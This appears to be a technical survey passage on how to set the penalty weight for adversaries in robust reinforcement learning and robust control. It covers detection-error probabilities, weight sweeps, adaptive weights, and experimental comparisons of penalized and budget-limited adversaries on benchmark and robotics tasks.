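Economists use a statistical test to decide how much doubt about the nominal model is reasonable, and Hansen and Sargent's *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* includes this method in its account of robust control. The detection-error probability measures how often an observer with limited data would confuse the adversary's model with the nominal one. It is the average of the rate at which the test picks the adversary's model when the nominal one generated the data and the rate at which it makes the opposite mistake. It is 50% for identical models and falls towards zero as they diverge.

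The argument for this test comes from Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*. A large error would already have shown up in the data, so a sensible decision maker worries about errors small enough for random shocks to hide. The procedure is as follows:

1. Count the real transitions available for comparison, N, and choose a target error rate, such as 10%.
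2. Train a policy at a trial λ and compute the adversary's model.
3. Simulate many records of length N from each model, and let a likelihood-ratio test guess which model produced each record.
4. Average the two error rates. If the result is below the target, the adversary is too easy to detect, so raise λ. If it is above the target, lower λ.

With normal noise and a constant shift of δ standard deviations, the error rate after N steps can be calculated without simulation as Φ(−δ√N/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a shift of 0.2σ, the error rate is about 31% after 25 steps, 16% after 100, and 2% after 400. Anderson and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the error rate that covers much more general models. For this shift and 100 steps, the bound is ½ exp(−0.5), or about 30%, so a designer who used it instead of the exact rate would allow too strong an adversary.

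The adversary's shift is about s/λ standard deviations, so λ = 5s produces a shift of 0.2σ. For a target of 10%, λ should be about 3.9s with 100 real transitions and 39s with 10,000. The adversary should therefore be weaker when there is more data, much as a budget based on a confidence interval shrinks with more data.

The table applies the test to 50 observed lotteries.

| λ | Adversary's failure probability | Detection-error probability |
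|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.155 | 28% |
| 10 | 0.232 | 10% |
| 6.6 | 0.336 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.451 | 0.1% |

A designer with a target of 10% and 50 real trials that agree with the nominal model would choose λ = 10, and the agent would take the lottery. To justify the certain 8, the designer would have to guard against a model that could be detected from the data 98% of the time.

The QuantEcon lecture applies the idea to a long-standing puzzle about US stock returns. One standard model of consumption can explain these returns only with a risk aversion of about 50, which seems far too high for real people. A 2009 paper by Barillas, Hansen and Sargent reinterprets most of this risk aversion as doubt about the model. With the lecture's discount factor of 0.995 per quarter, a risk aversion of 50 corresponds to λ = 4.1. The adversary then lowers each quarter's growth shock by 0.245 standard deviations,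 and an observer with 235 quarters of data would pick the wrong model about 3% of the time. At an error rate of 10%, λ is 6.0 and the matching risk aversion is 34. Moderate doubt about the model can therefore account for much of the puzzle, but matching a risk aversion of 50 requires rather strong doubt.

The worst case depends on the policy, so the same λ can give different error rates for two policies. *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* (2018) avoids this by choosing the size of a neighbourhood around the reference model so that no model inside it has an error rate below the target. This gives one number for comparing different estimators, but it means returning to a budget.

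Errors from different sources may also need different weights. *Robust portfolio optimization with multi-factor stochastic volatility* (2019) uses separate parameters for doubt about stock returns and about volatility. Raising any of them lowers the detection-error probability, but at different rates for the two volatility factors. More doubt about stocks reduces the investor's exposure to stocks, while more doubt about volatility increases the exposure to volatility. Similarly, if a robot's friction and motor strength have separate penalties, a stronger adversary may not always make the policy more cautious.

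The test has a serious limitation in robotics because the old policy's data may not cover the states where the adversary acts. If the old policy never went near a staircase, an adversary that acts only on staircases is undetectable at any strength. The record length must therefore be measured in visits to the states where the adversary intervenes. With no such visits, the error rate is 50% for every λ, and the test can't be used to choose λ.

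### Sweeping the weight

A sweep replaces statistical reasoning with trial and error. It takes more computation, but it measures what the designer cares about most:

1. Choose a range of weights, such as λ = s, 2s, 5s, 10s, 20s and 50s, and include a policy with no adversary.
2. Train each policy several times from different random seeds.
3. Freeze the policies and measure their return in the nominal simulator and under dynamics that played no part in training.
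4. Plot nominal return against return under those held-out dynamics. Discard any weight that does worse on both than another weight.
5. From the rest, choose the weight with the best held-out return among those whose nominal loss is acceptable.
6. Test the chosen policy on further dynamics that played no part in the choice.

Step 6 matters because the best score in a sweep is partly due to luck. For step 3, Kim and Sreenath provide a simple design. They multiply mass, inertia, friction and motor torque, one at a time, by factors from 0.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1. Factors from 0.8 to 1.2 lie within the training range. In their tests, raising friction above its nominal value barely changed the return of any method, so those runs can't help to choose a weight.

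The plot usually has steps, because many values of λ produce the same policy. Suppose the agent can also choose a hedge that pays 3.9 if the event that makes the lottery fail occurs, and 8.9 otherwise. The table shows the results that a sweep over λ would give.

| λ | Choice | Return at failure probability 0.1 | At 0.2 | At 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 8.1 | Lottery | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| 3.9 to 8.1 | Hedge | 8.4 | 7.9 | 7.4 |
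| Below 3.9 | Certain 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In some problems, the penalty weight λ doesn't change which solution is optimal. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (Andrews, Li and Shang, 2026) studies statisticians who penalize the KL divergence of the true data distribution from their model. For squared error and large samples, the ordinary maximum likelihood estimator is optimal at every λ unless the statistician also declares certain features of the model to be trustworthy.

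Where the weight does matter, Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may find it hard to specify, so they look for rules that do nearly as well as the best rule for each λ. In problems with one unknown parameter, they find that two simple families of rules adapt almost as well as far more flexible ones. The same idea applies to the table. If the designer can't decide between λ = 4 and λ = 20, the hedge is the safest choice because it falls short of the best option by at most 0.40, compared with 0.74 for the certain 8 and 1.0 for the lottery.

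Training with six weights and five seeds requires 30 runs, plus the tests. Estimating λ first from known errors or detection-error probabilities narrows the range, so a few weights on either side of the estimate may be enough.

### Adjusting the weight during training

A program can also adjust λ while the agent learns. The simplest rule measures the adversary's average divergence on each batch and makes the update

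λ ← λ + α (divergence − target),

where α is a small step size. If the adversary exceeds its target, λ rises and the adversary weakens. In the lottery with a target of 0.073, a program that starts at λ = 5 measures a divergence of 0.41 and raises λ until it reaches 10. Kim and Sreenath give this kind of update for 1/λ, but with the same sign. That would strengthen an adversary that is already over its target, so the sign needs reversing in code that stores 1/λ.

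Their method, RAPO (robust adversarial policy optimization), goes further and sets a separate weight at every state and action. It starts with a collection of simulators that differ in mass, friction and other parameters. Each simulator is deterministic, but choosing among them at random gives a spread of next states for the adversary to reweight. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The program runs the policy in the nominal simulator and stores the transitions.
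2. For each stored state and action, it draws m simulators from the collection and computes a next state with each. The critic, a network that estimates values, scores these states.
3. A second network, the temperature network, predicts 1/λ from the state and action. The program then corrects this prediction by repeated halving of an interval until the tilted distribution over the m next states has a divergence of ε from the equal weights it started with.
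4. The program uses the resulting robust value in the targets for an ordinary PPO update, and trains the temperature network to reach the target divergence without overshooting it.
5. It changes how often it will draw each simulator in the next round.

The network can learn this task because similar situations need similar weights. In Kim and Sreenath's example, a pendulum's mass is uncertain, and heavy pendulums are more likely to fail when the policy applies a large torque. The network can learn to predict a larger 1/λ for large torques, which shifts the targets towards the heavier pendulums.

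Step 5 adds a second adversary, with its own divergence limit κ. For each simulator, the program averages the critic's values of the next states. It then tilts the simulators' original probabilities towards those with low averages. With four equally likely simulators whose averages are 10, 9, 7 and 4, and κ = 0.2, the new probabilities are 10%, 14%, 23% and 53%. The total divergence is κ plus the average divergence within each simulator. A limit of 0.02 per step allows a discounted total of up to 2 at γ = 0.99, so κ and ε have to be converted to the same basis before they can be compared.

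In RAPO, the divergence over m sampled states can't exceed log m, which is 2.8 for m = 16, so a higher target ε can't be reached. Kim and Sreenath's short pseudocode subtracts λε from the robust value, as the formula for a budget requires, but the detailed version doesn't. In the lottery with ε = 0.41, the value is 5.49 with the subtraction and 7.53 without it. The loss for the temperature network fits the version without it. That loss rewards low value targets, and with the subtraction the network could lower them just by increasing λ, which would switch the adversary off.

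### A limit on the loss under attack

Andam and colleagues adjust a weight to reach a target return instead of a target divergence. Their adversary falsifies the agent's observations, keeping each within a fixed distance of the true one, and does not change the dynamics. Existing defences multiply a robustness term in the training loss by a fixed weight, which designers usually find with a sweep. Increasing this weight makes the policy more robust, which is the opposite of the effect of increasing λ.

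Such a fixed weight is a Lagrange multiplier that never changes. Andam and colleagues instead state the constraint explicitly and update the multiplier during training. Two of their methods, RaC-SA and RaC-Radial, limit the return lost under the worst attack to a chosen share of the agent's normal return. The third, RaC-Mono, requires only that the worst-case return never fall from one policy update to the next. After each batch, the program raises the weight if the policy violates the constraint and lowers it otherwise.

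The true worst-case return is unknown during training, so the program uses an upper bound on the loss. In RaC-SA this bound is 2 max|r|/(1−γ)² times the average difference between the policy's action probabilities with a true reading and with a falsified one. With rewards up to 1 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 20,000, so a difference of 0.01 gives a bound of 200, twice the largest possible return. Andam and colleagues therefore estimate the largest reward from recent data and rescale the gradients so that the constraint doesn't outweigh the task objective. They also drop the terms for changes in the policy between updates, which makes some constraint violations possible.

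Similar bounds for two other defences, Radial and WocaR-RL, contain the same difference in action probabilities. This helps explain why adding SA-Reg, a penalty on that difference, makes both more robust. On HalfCheetah, adding it raised WocaR-RL's score under its worst attack from −89 to 4,397.

In unusually thorough tests, Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers against each method on each robot, using about 1,400 processor-hours for each combination. The table gives the lowest return across three families of attacks.

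| Robustness term | Weight | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | Fixed | 3,796 | 1,129 | 401 |
| SA-Reg | Adjusted (RaC-SA) | 4,802 | 1,074 | 3,866 |
| Radial with SA-Reg | Fixed | 4,614 | 1,054 | 3,977 |
| Radial with SA-Reg | Adjusted (RaC-Radial) | 3,728 | 1,487 | 4,644 |
| WocaR-RL with SA-Reg | Fixed | 4,397 | 1,151 | 4,444 |
| WocaR-RL with SA-Reg | Adjusted (RaC-Mono) | 4,670 | 1,157 | 1,603 |

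Adjusting the weight helped in six of the nine comparisons, although one of those gains was negligible. The fixed weights came from a search, so the gains aren't just the result of a badly tuned baseline. Training took about two and a half hours or less without the adjustment, which added 19 minutes for RaC-SA and 29 for RaC-Radial.

The designer still has to choose the tolerated loss. Under one family of attacks, RaC-Radial scored 888 on HalfCheetah with a tolerance of 10%, 4,680 with 20% and 3,769 with 50%. On Walker2d, RaC-SA's score fell from 4,858 at 10% to 1,679 at 50%. A tolerance of 20% worked reasonably well for both methods on all three robots, unlike most fixed weights.

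But the bound is so crude that the tolerance guarantees nothing about the actual loss and works as a tuning parameter instead. The RaC-SA policy for HalfCheetah had a tolerance of 50% and lost only 4% of its return under the worst attack. The one for Hopper had a tolerance of 20% and lost 53%.

A designer could apply the same idea to dynamics by lowering λ whenever the policy loses too much return in disturbed simulators. These simulators must stay the same throughout, because if the designer measured the loss against the penalized adversary instead, lowering λ would strengthen the adversary and increase the loss, which would lower λ again. Andam and colleagues avoid this loop because their limit on the falsified readings is fixed.

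### Whether a target brings the budget back

A target for the divergence looks much like the budget that the penalty was supposed to replace. This objection is correct for RAPO, whose separate weights only enforce a budget at every state and action, so the adversary again uses its full budget even where the disturbance matters little.

Adjusting a single λ to meet a target average divergence is closer to setting a budget for the whole trajectory, as in the constraint preferences that Christensen describes. The adversary still concentrates its disturbances where the stakes are highest, and λ adapts to the units of reward. But the designer has to choose the target, and so loses the advantage of not having to say how wrong the model might be.

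Adjusting λ to meet a divergence target can also strengthen the adversary when the agent becomes more cautious, which doesn't happen with a fixed λ. Suppose the agent faces the large lottery and then a small one that pays 1 or 0, and the target is a total divergence of 0.41. At λ = 5, the adversary meets this target almost entirely on the large lottery. The agent then learns to take a certain 8 instead of that lottery, so the adversary has nothing to disturb there. To restore the divergence to 0.41, the program lowers λ to 0.5, and the adversary raises the small lottery's failure probability from 0.12 to 0.45. At this lower λ, the large lottery is worth only 1.15 to the agent, so the agent has even less reason to choose it again.

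The remedy is to use the target only to find a reasonable λ, then freeze λ and finish training. The final policy solves a penalized problem with a known weight, so the guarantees for such problems apply. A lower limit on λ gives some protection while λ is still being adjusted.

The designer can also combine the penalty with a hard limit. The limit rules out models that the designer considers impossible, and the penalty ranks the rest. Andrews and colleagues call the resulting preferences constrained multiplier preferences. If the lottery's failure probability can't exceed 0.3, its value never drops below 7, however small λ is. At λ = 1 it is 7.15, compared with 2.30 without the limit. The designer has to justify the limit, but a mistake in λ then does much less harm.

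### Signs of a badly set weight

A λ that is too low usually shows up in several of these ways:

- The nominal return falls well below that of an agent trained without an adversary, and the return under held-out dynamics doesn't improve.
- The penalty makes up most of the agent's estimated value.
- The adversary makes the worst outcome almost certain, or pushes at the simulator's maximum force most of the time.
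- The adversary's pushes keep growing during training, which suggests that λ is below the breakdown point.
- Policies trained from different seeds differ widely, because learning at a low λ depends on rare bad outcomes and takes far more data.
- A short record of real data would be enough to rule out the adversary's model.

The signs of a λ that is too high are less dramatic:

- The policy behaves like one trained without an adversary, and its return drops just as fast when the dynamics change.
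- The divergence is close to zero everywhere, including at dangerous states.
- The adversary's disturbances are smaller than errors that engineers have already measured.

Weak disturbances can have other causes. The adversary network may need more training, or the simulator may be deterministic, in which case a KL penalty on next states has no effect at any λ. The policy may also already be safe. If the agent takes the certain payoff of 8, the adversary has nothing to disturb, so the logged divergence is zero even at λ = 5. Recording the divergence for rejected actions as well shows whether this is the cause. In this example, the divergence for the rejected lottery is 0.41.

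## Measured results against budget-limited adversaries

Few experiments compare a penalty directly with a budget, and the three described first use small or linear problems. In those three, penalized and budgeted policies were about equally robust, and the penalty often took less computing time. The more striking results, on simulated robots and a quadrotor, come from methods that keep a budget and take only their mathematics from the penalty approach.

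### An exact comparison on a ring of 14 states

Zhang and colleagues compared the two on the ring of risky, medium and safe zones described earlier. They knew the transition probabilities and used exact gradients. Their method reached the optimal policy in all seven settings they tried, after 67 to 234 steps. Any difference between the policies therefore comes from the objective, not from scarce data or a badly trained network.

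The table counts the states from which the optimal policy heads for each zone or stays there.

| Chance of missing the target | λ | Risky zone | Medium zone | Safe zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 1 | 1 | 13 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 2% | 0.33 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 30% | 100 | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| 30% | 10 | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| 30% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 13 |

Only the state with the largest reward remains in the risky column. An agent that starts there stays until a missed step moves it off that state, then goes to a safer zone. Lowering λ mostly changes the policy a few states at a time, starting with those nearest the safe zone.

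To measure robustness, Zhang and colleagues let a budgeted adversary attack each trained policy. The adversary could pick any dynamics within a KL ball at every state and action. They recorded the worst-case return for balls of increasing size, and ran the same attack on an ordinary risk-neutral policy and on a policy trained against a KL budget.

Under strong attacks, the penalized policies did better than the risk-neutral one. They were about as robust as the budgeted policy, and sometimes more so, especially when the attacker's ball was much larger than the one in training. Policies trained with a smaller λ tended to score lower under weak attacks and higher under strong ones.

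This scoring favours budgeted training, which maximizes the same worst-case return. When the attack is the same size as the training budget, a penalized policy can at best tie with the budgeted one. The penalty's lead under larger attacks is weaker evidence than it looks. In the lottery example, an agent trained with a budget of 0.044 chooses the lottery over a guaranteed return of 7.9, while an agent trained with λ = 5 takes the guaranteed return. If the real failure probability is 0.45, the penalized agent gets 7.9 and the budgeted one averages 5.5. An agent trained with a budget of 0.41 would also have taken the 7.9, so the penalized agent won because it trained against a stronger adversary.

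A second test used robust fitted-Z iteration, the method for fixed datasets, on a ring of 100 states. A typical run took about five hours on a machine with an A100 graphics card. The learned policies were close to optimal and more robust than the risk-neutral policy, increasingly so as λ fell. Smaller values of λ also made training less stable and slower to converge, and the learning rate and batch size had to be tuned carefully to get good results. The instability is consistent with the theory, in which the data requirement grows exponentially as λ shrinks. The test did not include a budgeted policy, so it provides no evidence on whether training with a budget would have been smoother.

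### Small problems that the agent has to explore

He et al. ran six versions of their exploration algorithm, ORBIT, with one penalized and one budgeted version for each of total variation, KL and chi-squared divergence. For the ordinary agent, they used a total variation penalty with λ = 10,000, which switches off the adversary and leaves the rest of the program unchanged.

The first test problem has five states and lasts three steps. At the first step, the agent picks an action from 0 to 4. Action 0 has a 50% chance of reaching a state that gives a reward of 1 at each remaining step. Each higher action adds 0.05 to the immediate reward but lowers that chance by ten percentage points. In the test environments, a fraction q of the transitions that would have reached the rewarding state lead instead to a state with no reward.

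After 1,000 training episodes, the penalized policies scored about the same as the budgeted ones. The ordinary agent's return fell steeply as q rose, and all the robust policies beat it once q exceeded 0.6.

The transition probabilities explain these results. Without an adversary, the best policy starts with action 0, which earns 1.11 on average at q = 0 but only 0.11 at q = 1. Starting with action 4 earns 0.62 and 0.42. The two choices earn the same at q = 0.61, which is about where the robust policies overtook the ordinary one. At the strengths that He and colleagues used, the exact robust solution for all six versions is to choose action 4 at every step, so results on this problem cannot distinguish penalties from budgets.

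The adversaries' strengths didn't match either. The budget-limited adversary had a KL budget of 0.5, while the KL-penalized adversary with λ = 0.1 reached a divergence of about 0.76 at the first step. The mismatch was harmless here only because both adversaries were strong enough to lead to the same policy.

The second problem was Frozen Lake, a standard exercise in which the agent must cross a grid of ice without falling into holes. It earns a reward of 1 only if it is at the goal when the 25-step episode ends. The agent slipped sideways 10% of the time in training, and the tests also reversed its chosen direction with a probability of up to 30%. The robust versions beat the ordinary one in most cases, but He and colleagues don't rank penalties against budgets on this problem.

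It is also unclear how much tuning each version received. The final budgets were 0.15 for total variation, 0.15 for KL and 0.5 for chi-squared, and the final penalty weights were 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, respectively. He and colleagues say they chose these six settings from seven candidate values between 0.001 and 1, but four of the settings are not among the candidates.

The Frozen Lake results show how pessimistic the theory can be. The regret bound for a KL penalty contains the factor λ exp(H/λ), which has more than 100 digits for H = 25 and λ = 0.1. Learning still converged within 1,000 episodes. One reason is that the bound allows for a return of up to 25 per episode, but the agent can earn at most 1, which reduces the exponential from e²⁵⁰ to e¹⁰. He et al. also used a much simpler exploration bonus than the theoretical one.

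Training times on Frozen Lake depended on the divergence:

- With KL, the penalty has a closed formula and trained faster than the budget, which requires a search.
- With total variation, the penalty was only slightly faster. He and colleagues had written a quick solver for the budget, which sorts the states by value and moves probability from the best to the worst.
- With chi-squared, both versions require a search. The penalty took longer than any of the total variation and KL versions, but less time than the chi-squared budget.

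The program also stored and reused earlier results, and versions that explored more took longer. The times therefore partly reflect programming choices.

A third experiment tested how hard it is to learn in rarely visited states, using only a total variation budget of 1/3. The agent reaches a critical state with probability b in training, and the adversary raises this to b + 1/3. One of the ten actions in that state is better than the rest. As He and colleagues lowered b, the policy learned in 1,000 episodes fell further short of the best policy. With b = 0.01, for example, the agent would reach the critical state about ten times, barely enough to try each action once.

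### Linear problems and the cost of the search

Tang and colleagues compared their penalized algorithm, R2PVI, with budgeted algorithms that use the same latent factors. They tested the algorithms on a simulated problem with linear structure and on an American put option, which gives its owner the right to sell an asset at a fixed price at any time before a deadline. In the second test, the agent decides when to exercise the option.

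With a suitable λ, penalizing the adversary produced robust policies equivalent to those trained against a budget-limited adversary. This supports the theory that the two methods can match, but the penalty saves no work if the designer must first solve the budgeted problem to find the matching λ.

The difference in computation is more useful. A budgeted algorithm searches for a separate penalty weight or truncation level for each latent factor at each step, so a problem with 20 factors and 10 steps requires 200 searches. R2PVI needs no searches with a total variation or KL penalty. Tang and colleagues found that it required much less computation than the budgeted algorithms and about as much as an algorithm with no adversary. The reduction should be smaller with a chi-squared penalty, which still requires searches.

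Penalties can also be combined with neural networks. The 2024 work by Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar covers general function approximation and includes an algorithm that learns from both a fixed dataset and new interaction. But the two deep-learning studies below both use budgets.

### Exponential tilting on a quadrotor

Kim and Sreenath's RAPO has a KL budget at every state and action but finds the worst case by exponential tilting, as a penalized method does. They tested it on a simulated quadrotor that has to guide a payload on a flexible cable along a looping path. In training, the payload weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long. The test used a 0.5 kg payload and a 1 m cable, and doubled the range of the random forces and torques.

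The baselines for RAPO were plain PPO and three robust methods. Domain randomization varies the simulator's parameters at random. EPOpt does the same but concentrates on the episodes with the lowest returns. The third is robust adversarial reinforcement learning, whose adversary pushes the quadrotor.

| Method | Error in training conditions (cm) | Error in shifted conditions (cm) | Crashes in shifted conditions |
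|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 | 18.2 | 40% |
| Domain randomization | 7.8 | 14.6 | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 | 13.9 | 16% |
| Robust adversarial RL | 8.4 | 15.2 | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 | 9.4 | 0% |

RAPO's error rose by about a quarter under the shift, while the other methods' errors rose by between 53% and 143%. These errors cover only episodes without a crash, which leaves out the other methods' worst failures, so RAPO's lead is probably larger than the table shows.

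The crash rates are less precise. Kim and Sreenath report them for 20 episodes, but each crash would then count for five percentage points, so the figures of 12% and 16% can't come from a single set of 20. Zero crashes in 20 episodes is also consistent with a true crash rate of up to 14%, so the result is clearly better than PPO's 40% but not clearly better than domain randomization's 12%.

This is good evidence for RAPO but not for penalties. RAPO has two budgets, one for the next state and one for the mixture of simulators, and Kim and Sreenath didn't test a penalized version. RAPO's advantage over the adversary that pushes may also come from what each can change. RAPO trains on simulators with different physical parameters, and the test changed the payload and the cable, whose length an adversary can't change by pushing.

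Domain randomization is a closer comparison because it also varies the simulator's parameters. RAPO's lower error suggests that emphasizing harmful outcomes works better than treating all variations equally, though RAPO does more computation at every step.

The tests with rescaled physics on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, separate the parts of RAPO more clearly. Over five training runs per setting, RAPO stayed close to PPO within the training range and kept much more of its return outside it. Kim and Sreenath then removed parts of the method:

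- Without the network that predicts 1/λ, the program still tilted the probabilities, but it found the weight by a search that stopped after a limited number of rounds. The policy was less robust.
- Without the reweighting of simulators, the program drew them uniformly but still tilted the next-state probabilities. The policy matched RAPO for small changes and fell behind for larger ones.
- Without either part, the program ran ordinary PPO on uniformly drawn simulators. This policy's return fell the most steeply.

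The last two versions differ only in the tilting, so comparing them gives the best evidence that tilting itself helps. But a penalty and a budget both lead to tilting. They differ in how λ varies between states, and every version of RAPO that tilts adjusts λ to meet a budget. To test a penalty, an engineer could replace the predicted weights with a constant and leave everything else unchanged.

### A budgeted version of soft actor-critic

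*DR-SAC* adds a KL budget to soft actor-critic (SAC) and learns from a fixed dataset. One network learns the penalty weight that enforces the budget at each state and action. A second learns to generate more next states, because the single recorded one is not enough to estimate a worst case. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained DR-SAC on five simulated control tasks, then tested it with changed physics or with noise added to observations and actions.

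DR-SAC was more robust than SAC on all five tasks. On the pendulum, its return was 35% better than SAC's when the pendulum's length changed by 20%. On HalfCheetah, its return stayed above 6,300 when the damping in the back leg changed by up to 50%, while SAC's fell below 5,950, a difference of about 6%. The largest reported gain was on LunarLander, where DR-SAC's return was 9.8 times SAC's when engine power fell by 30%. This ratio is not very informative, because LunarLander scores can be zero or negative, and any method looks many times better than one that scores close to zero.

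The only other robust method in the comparison was RFQI, which uses a total variation budget. The results don't show much about which kind of budget is better, for three reasons.

RFQI failed on the pendulum and HalfCheetah even with unchanged physics, so those results don't measure its robustness. Cui and colleagues suggest that the dataset caused the failures, because RFQI keeps the agent close to the recorded actions, and 30% to 50% of those were random.

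On LunarLander, DR-SAC earned a return of 240 and RFQI earned 201 before any change to the environment. With engine power changed by 20%, DR-SAC still earned 240, while RFQI earned below 180. Because DR-SAC was already 39 points ahead without the change, more than half of its lead at 20% may not be due to robustness.

The tuning was also uneven. On each task, Cui and colleagues tried three to ten KL budgets for DR-SAC and kept the best. They then used the same number as RFQI's total variation budget, although the two divergences have different scales. On Cartpole, this number was 0.75. If a transition has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, the adversary can raise that chance to about 18% with a KL budget of 0.75, and to about 75% with a total variation budget of 0.75. RFQI may therefore have trained against a far stronger adversary than DR-SAC did.

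The training times, in minutes, are more informative.

| Method | Cartpole | LunarLander | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 2 | 16 | 13 |
| DR-SAC | 4 | 36 | 32 |
| FQI (RFQI without robustness) | 7 | 17 | 14 |
| RFQI | 93 | 238 | 159 |

RFQI is slow because it takes 1,000 small optimization steps to find its truncation levels at every update, while DR-SAC takes five to find its penalty weights. Cutting RFQI to five steps on LunarLander reduced its training time to 12 minutes, but its return with unchanged physics fell from 201 to 176.

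These times also bear on one of the main arguments for penalties, that they save computation. On the pendulum, a version of DR-SAC that searched for the exact weight at every state and action took 260 minutes to train. The version that used a network to predict the weights took 4.7 minutes and produced a policy that was about as robust. Plain SAC took 1.7 minutes. A constant λ would remove the search, but it could save at most about three minutes over the version with the network. The large savings that Tang and colleagues found therefore apply to budgeted methods that search separately each time, and much less to those that learn to predict the answer.

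A penalty might also simplify DR-SAC. With a constant λ, DR-SAC could fit the expected exponential directly from single recorded transitions, as robust fitted-Z iteration does, so it wouldn't need a network to generate next states. Cui and colleagues found that one type of network gave unstable results even with unchanged physics, and another took at least 4.5 times as long to train.

### How to run a fair test

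RAPO and DR-SAC would both be good starting points for a fair test, because a penalized version of either requires only small changes. The test could proceed as follows:

1. Use one program for both methods, with the same divergence, nominal model, data and networks. The penalized version holds λ constant, and the budgeted version adjusts it to meet ε at every state and action. Include a version with a very large λ as the ordinary agent.
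2. Match the adversaries. Train the ordinary agent, freeze it, and compute each adversary's best response to it. Adjust λ until both adversaries have the same total discounted divergence. Using the same frozen policy for both matters because a cautious policy may leave an adversary nothing to disturb.
3. Try the same number of strengths for each method, spread over a similar range around the matched values, with the same number of training runs for each.
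4. Choose the best strength for each method on one set of changed dynamics, and report the results on another set that played no part in training or tuning.
5. Score every policy by its ordinary return, without penalties. The penalized value would favour the penalty, and the worst case within a KL ball would favour the budget.

Step 2 gives the sweep a common starting point, but it doesn't make the two agents equally cautious. Suppose the agent has to choose between the lottery and a guaranteed 7.

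| Adversary in training | Divergence on the lottery | Value of the lottery to the agent | Choice | Return if failure probability is 0.1 | Return if it is 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.41 | 7.5 | Lottery | 9 | 5.5 |
| Budget, ε = 0.41 | 0.41 | 5.5 | Certain 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Penalty, λ = 2.6 | 1.5 | 5.5 | Certain 7 | 7 | 7 |

The first two adversaries have the same divergence, but the penalized agent is less cautious because the adversary's penalty counts towards the agent's value. The penalty would look better in a test with a failure probability below 0.3, and the budget would look better in one above 0.3. Lowering λ to 2.6 removes the difference.

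The comparison should therefore cover the whole range of strengths, using the same plot as an ordinary sweep. The method whose curve is higher gives more robustness for the same loss of nominal return.

The test problem also has to include decisions with different stakes. In a single choice between a lottery and a certain payoff, a sweep over λ and a sweep over ε produce the same two policies. The methods differ when an agent faces both large and small risks, because only the penalized adversary concentrates on the large ones.

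For the same reason, the type of change can decide the result. The longer cable in the quadrotor test affects every step of an episode, which should favour a budget at every step. In He and colleagues' first problem, only the transition with the most at stake changes, which should favour a penalty. A fair test needs to include both types of change and score them separately, so that designers can look up the score for the type they expect.

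A further test would measure how well λ and ε transfer when an engineer tunes them on one task and uses them unchanged on another with different rewards. A fixed λ should do badly unless the engineer rescales it by the typical spread of next-state values, so the test should include a rescaled version.

Detecting rare failures requires many test episodes. To show with 95% confidence that a policy crashes less than 5% of the time, an engineer needs 59 episodes in a row without a crash, about three times as many as in the quadrotor test.
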